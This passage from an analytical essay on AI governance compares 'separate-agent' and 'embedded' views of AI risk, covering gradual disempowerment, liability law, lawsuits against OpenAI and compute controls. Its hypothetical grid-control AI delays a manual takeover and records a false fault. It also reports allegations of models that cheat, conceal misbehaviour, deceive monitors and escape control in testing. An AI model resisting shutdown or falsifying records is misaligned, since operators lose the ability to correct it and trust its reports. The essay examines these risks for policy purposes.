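*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how such dependence builds up. For example, an organisation adopts an AI system for hiring and redesigns its procedures around the results. Staff become skilled at working with the system and lose practice at working without it. Engineers build other software that depends on it. When the organisation wants a better system, modifying the old one is easier than starting again, so the old system shapes its successor.

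Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude that some AI systems are now a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They count a system as an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and find it hard to bypass. They say nothing about consciousness and do not propose legal personhood. On their account, an AI system becomes an actor by being embedded, which is nearly the opposite of the usual separate-agent view.

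The test seems too easy to pass. Drivers arrange their behaviour around traffic lights, treat a red light as a decision and can't easily override it. Old payroll software can be nearly impossible to remove. Lock-in gives a system lasting influence but not aims, and a government that mistook one for the other might try to negotiate with the system instead of its vendor.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also argue that AI systems differ from markets in having identifiable boundaries. That is true of a bank's fraud detector but much less true of agents that start copies of themselves and use models from several companies.

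Their remedy is still worth considering. They want checks and balances among many authorities, as in a federal constitution, so that no actor gains too much power over the others. Such checks would be useful even if the AI systems were only tools, because the firms that own them would be subject to the same checks.

### Losing control although nothing escapes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry about dependence, arguing that people could permanently lose influence over their civilisation without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone.

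The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that economies and governments need people. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%, so firms need people as both workers and customers. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on soldiers being willing to shoot.

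If AI systems do most of the work, this second protection weakens. Firms that insist on human workers lose business to firms that don't. Wages fall as a share of income, and consumers have less power over what the economy produces. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue, which often depend little on their citizens' consent.

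In the milder outcome, people remain rich but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities in a booming economy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared the money, this would move the problem rather than solve it. People who live on state payments no longer support the state with their taxes, and the state gains power over them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They write that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions will not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for solving the problem.

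The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the decline is inevitable. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. It is only a partial counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Still, Norway's case suggests that strong institutions can last if people build them before the money arrives.

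Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that such scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often provoked organised resistance. Feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects conflict, reversals and large differences between countries. He also thinks the *expectation* of powerful AI could cause a sudden social break, which he calls a "social singularity", much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

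Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they claim that people gradually lose the means to resist. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it achieves little when machines can replace them the next day. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a self-fulfilling expectation, in which firms stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take, and then need AI because nobody has the skills.

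Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early years, when governments and employers still need people, which is a reason to pass protective laws early. Gradual disempowerment is a kind of catastrophe that is consistent with the embedded view, but it counts against the claim that embedding AI in society makes it safe. Security measures against a breakout would not prevent gradual disempowerment.

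### A power grid run by an AI system

A hypothetical utility that supplies two million homes buys an AI system to forecast demand, decide which power stations run, and operate switches. The system saves money, and within five years the utility cuts its control-room staff from 40 to 8. One hot evening, an engineer sees odd commands going to a substation and orders the system to hand over to manual control. The system waits eleven minutes and records a communications fault that never happened, but nobody loses power.

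An investigator who holds the separate-agent view would focus on the false record, because the system may have learned that handing over control lowers its score. She would rerun the evening with small changes, test whether the system behaves better when it recognises a drill, and find out what else its credentials would let it do. She might recommend retraining it and installing a switch that works without its cooperation.

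An investigator who holds the embedded view would first examine the contract. The utility may pay the vendor a bonus for every hour without manual control. He would ask who approved the staff cuts, and whether eight people could run the grid by hand on a hot evening. He might recommend a minimum number of operators, regular drills and a change to the bonus.

He would also ask which other utilities use the same system. Suppose ten of them do, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures that year is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the chance that all ten utilities fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the only possible cause of failure is a flaw in the shared model that would stop all ten, that chance is 1%.

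Sienicki and Sienicki point out that connections between failures don't change the expected total loss if the losses simply add up. Losses from power grid failures don't simply add up, because a utility in trouble normally imports electricity from its neighbours.

| | Questions on the separate-agent view | Questions on the embedded view |
|---|---|---|
| The delay | Was the system trying to keep control? | What did the vendor and the utility reward? |
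| The false record | Does the system deceive people in other situations? | Who checks the records, and against what? |
| Access | Could it create accounts or reach other networks? | Who gave it the switches, and under what rules? |
| Shutdown | Would it resist or work around a shutdown? | Could the staff run the grid without it? |
| Other utilities | Would copies elsewhere act the same way or cooperate? | Would one flaw stop them all? |
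| What an investigator may miss | Staff cuts and incentives that would make even an honest system dangerous | A disposition to deceive that would survive a new contract and more staff |

Each omission could undermine the other investigator's remedy. A reliable off switch is of little use if nobody can run the grid after the system is shut down, and forty operators can't supervise a system whose records are false.

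### Who answers for a "rogue" system

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has complained that talk of autonomous AI excuses the company that built it. If the utility's customers had lost power, the vendor might have said that the system acted on its own.

One can regard an AI system as a separate agent and still hold its maker responsible for harm it causes. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for certain kinds of harm even after taking reasonable care. A traditional example is the keeper of a tiger, who is liable even though the tiger acted by itself. A court does not need to decide what the tiger intended. Employers, too, often have to pay for harm that their employees do at work, although employees are agents in the fullest sense.

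Under Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, before the summer's incidents. The law firm Baker Botts traces the idea to a 1979 remark from IBM that a computer can't be accountable, and says that accountability therefore falls on the people and organisations behind it. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm, cases in which no AI escaped.

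This is weaker than strict liability. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that others share the fault, or that nobody could have foreseen it. The last argument may be the most useful to AI companies, because their systems do surprising things.

But here the separate-agent view helps the victim. A company that has warned the public for years that its models might pursue goals of their own will find it hard to call such behaviour unforeseeable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

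Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of violating California's law against unfair business practices by misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has not yet had a chance to defend itself in court.

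The nuisance claim suits this case because it doesn't depend on a sale. A coalition of state attorneys general had earlier described the model as one that OpenAI "released", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), but OpenAI was still testing it. Laws about defective products would fit badly, since Hugging Face had not bought the agents that attacked it.

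Bonta's complaint combines the two views. It describes OpenAI's models as agents that cheat, conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), but Bonta blames OpenAI for building and testing such models without enough protection. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Singling out OpenAI may be unfair to it as a competitor, but if every major laboratory has identified the problem, it was easier for OpenAI to foresee.

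The penalties in the suit could be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, less than the list price of the AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses in a year. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could cost far more.

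Florida's June 2026 suit over harm to ChatGPT's users pleads strict liability, negligence and other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls the suit's treatment of ChatGPT as a product its most consequential part. Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to defective products, while someone harmed by a service usually has to prove carelessness, and neither rule requires proof of what ChatGPT intended.

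Liability works less well for the largest risks, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose an experiment has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a company worth $500 billion has an expected loss of only $50 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. And if people lost control of AI for good, there might be no court to award damages. These limits are the best reason for someone who fears a breakout to want rules that apply beforehand as well as liability.

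Responsibility is also hard to assign when many parties contribute. Bengio and colleagues say that developers, companies that use agents, cloud providers and open-source projects share it, and that none of them can make agents safe alone. They add that known methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that companies need stronger incentives to use them. This supports Khlaaf's view of the causes, and one can accept that view and still say that the agents misbehaved.

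### Where current laws and proposals fit

As part of a voluntary accord they signed in September, six companies have promised the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An audit assumes that a company controls its systems and can answer for them, which fits the embedded view. How much it helps someone who fears a breakout depends on what the auditors examine. Checking that staff respond to alarms is useful, but it won't reveal a model's hidden aims. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what they should check.

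The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is much closer to the separate-agent view. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It treats capability as dangerous regardless of how people intend to use it. However, someone who expects gradual disempowerment could support the bill without believing that any AI will try to escape. An article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objects that the ban would apply to existing systems.

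The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates uses. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, it sorts systems by the risk of their application, so a model that helps run a power grid has heavier duties than one that recommends films. They complain that this scrutiny comes after developers have settled what a model can do. The Act also puts extra duties on the developers of very large models, with a threshold based on training computation, so it doesn't treat AI purely as part of its infrastructure. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 at the earliest.

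### Controls on computing

The views conflict most sharply over computing power. Mueller warns that many proposals to govern AI would require "extraordinary centralizations of power that could backfire on their proponents". To ensure that nobody trains a forbidden model, a government would have to know what is being run on every large cluster of chips. The same chips can also be used to forecast weather and design drugs. An agency that could inspect and stop all this computing would have power over much of the economy, and a later government could use that power against its critics or to protect favoured firms.

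One answer to the concern that controls on computing could centralise power is to limit the controls. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed controls threaten privacy and could centralise power, and they propose guardrails. A rule that covers only the largest training clusters would affect a handful of very rich companies and leave universities and hobbyists alone. A second answer is that power is already concentrating in those companies, so doing nothing would centralise it too.

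The first answer is good for now, but it weakens if training spreads over many smaller sites, as Kryś and colleagues expect. Regulators would then have to watch more and more machines to get the same result, and the limited rule would gradually become the sweeping one that Mueller fears. The second answer shows that private power needs checking too, but not that a government should have unlimited power to check it. Reporting duties and security standards for the largest clusters seem defensible on either view. Justifying control over computing in general would take much stronger evidence that a breakout is close.

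| Measure | Separate-agent view | Embedded view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests and minimal permissions for agents | For: makes a sandbox exit harder | For: a basic engineering precaution | Both support it |
| Secure storage of weights | For: prevents exfiltration | For: prevents theft by criminals and states | Both support it |
| Trained staff and practised shutdowns | For: people can act on a warning | For: limits dependence and damage | Both support it |
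| Incident reports and outside audits | For, if they cover models' behaviour | For, if they cover companies' conduct | Both support it |
| Liability whatever the AI "intended" | For, but too late for a permanent loss of control | For: stops firms from avoiding responsibility | Both support it, the embedded view more strongly |
| Research on hidden aims | For: a central remedy | Useful, but one safeguard among many | Mainly the separate-agent view |
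| Rules for particular uses | Little help before deployment | For: a central remedy | Mainly the embedded view |
| Competition policy | Wary: more developers may race, with more weights to protect | For: limits concentrated power | Conflict |
| Ban or pause on superintelligence | Often for: the surest way to stop growth | Often against: costly, and may concentrate power | Conflict |
| Sweeping controls on computing | Some are for: they would reach every large training run | Against: Mueller's warning about centralised power | Conflict, which limiting the rules to the largest clusters would reduce |
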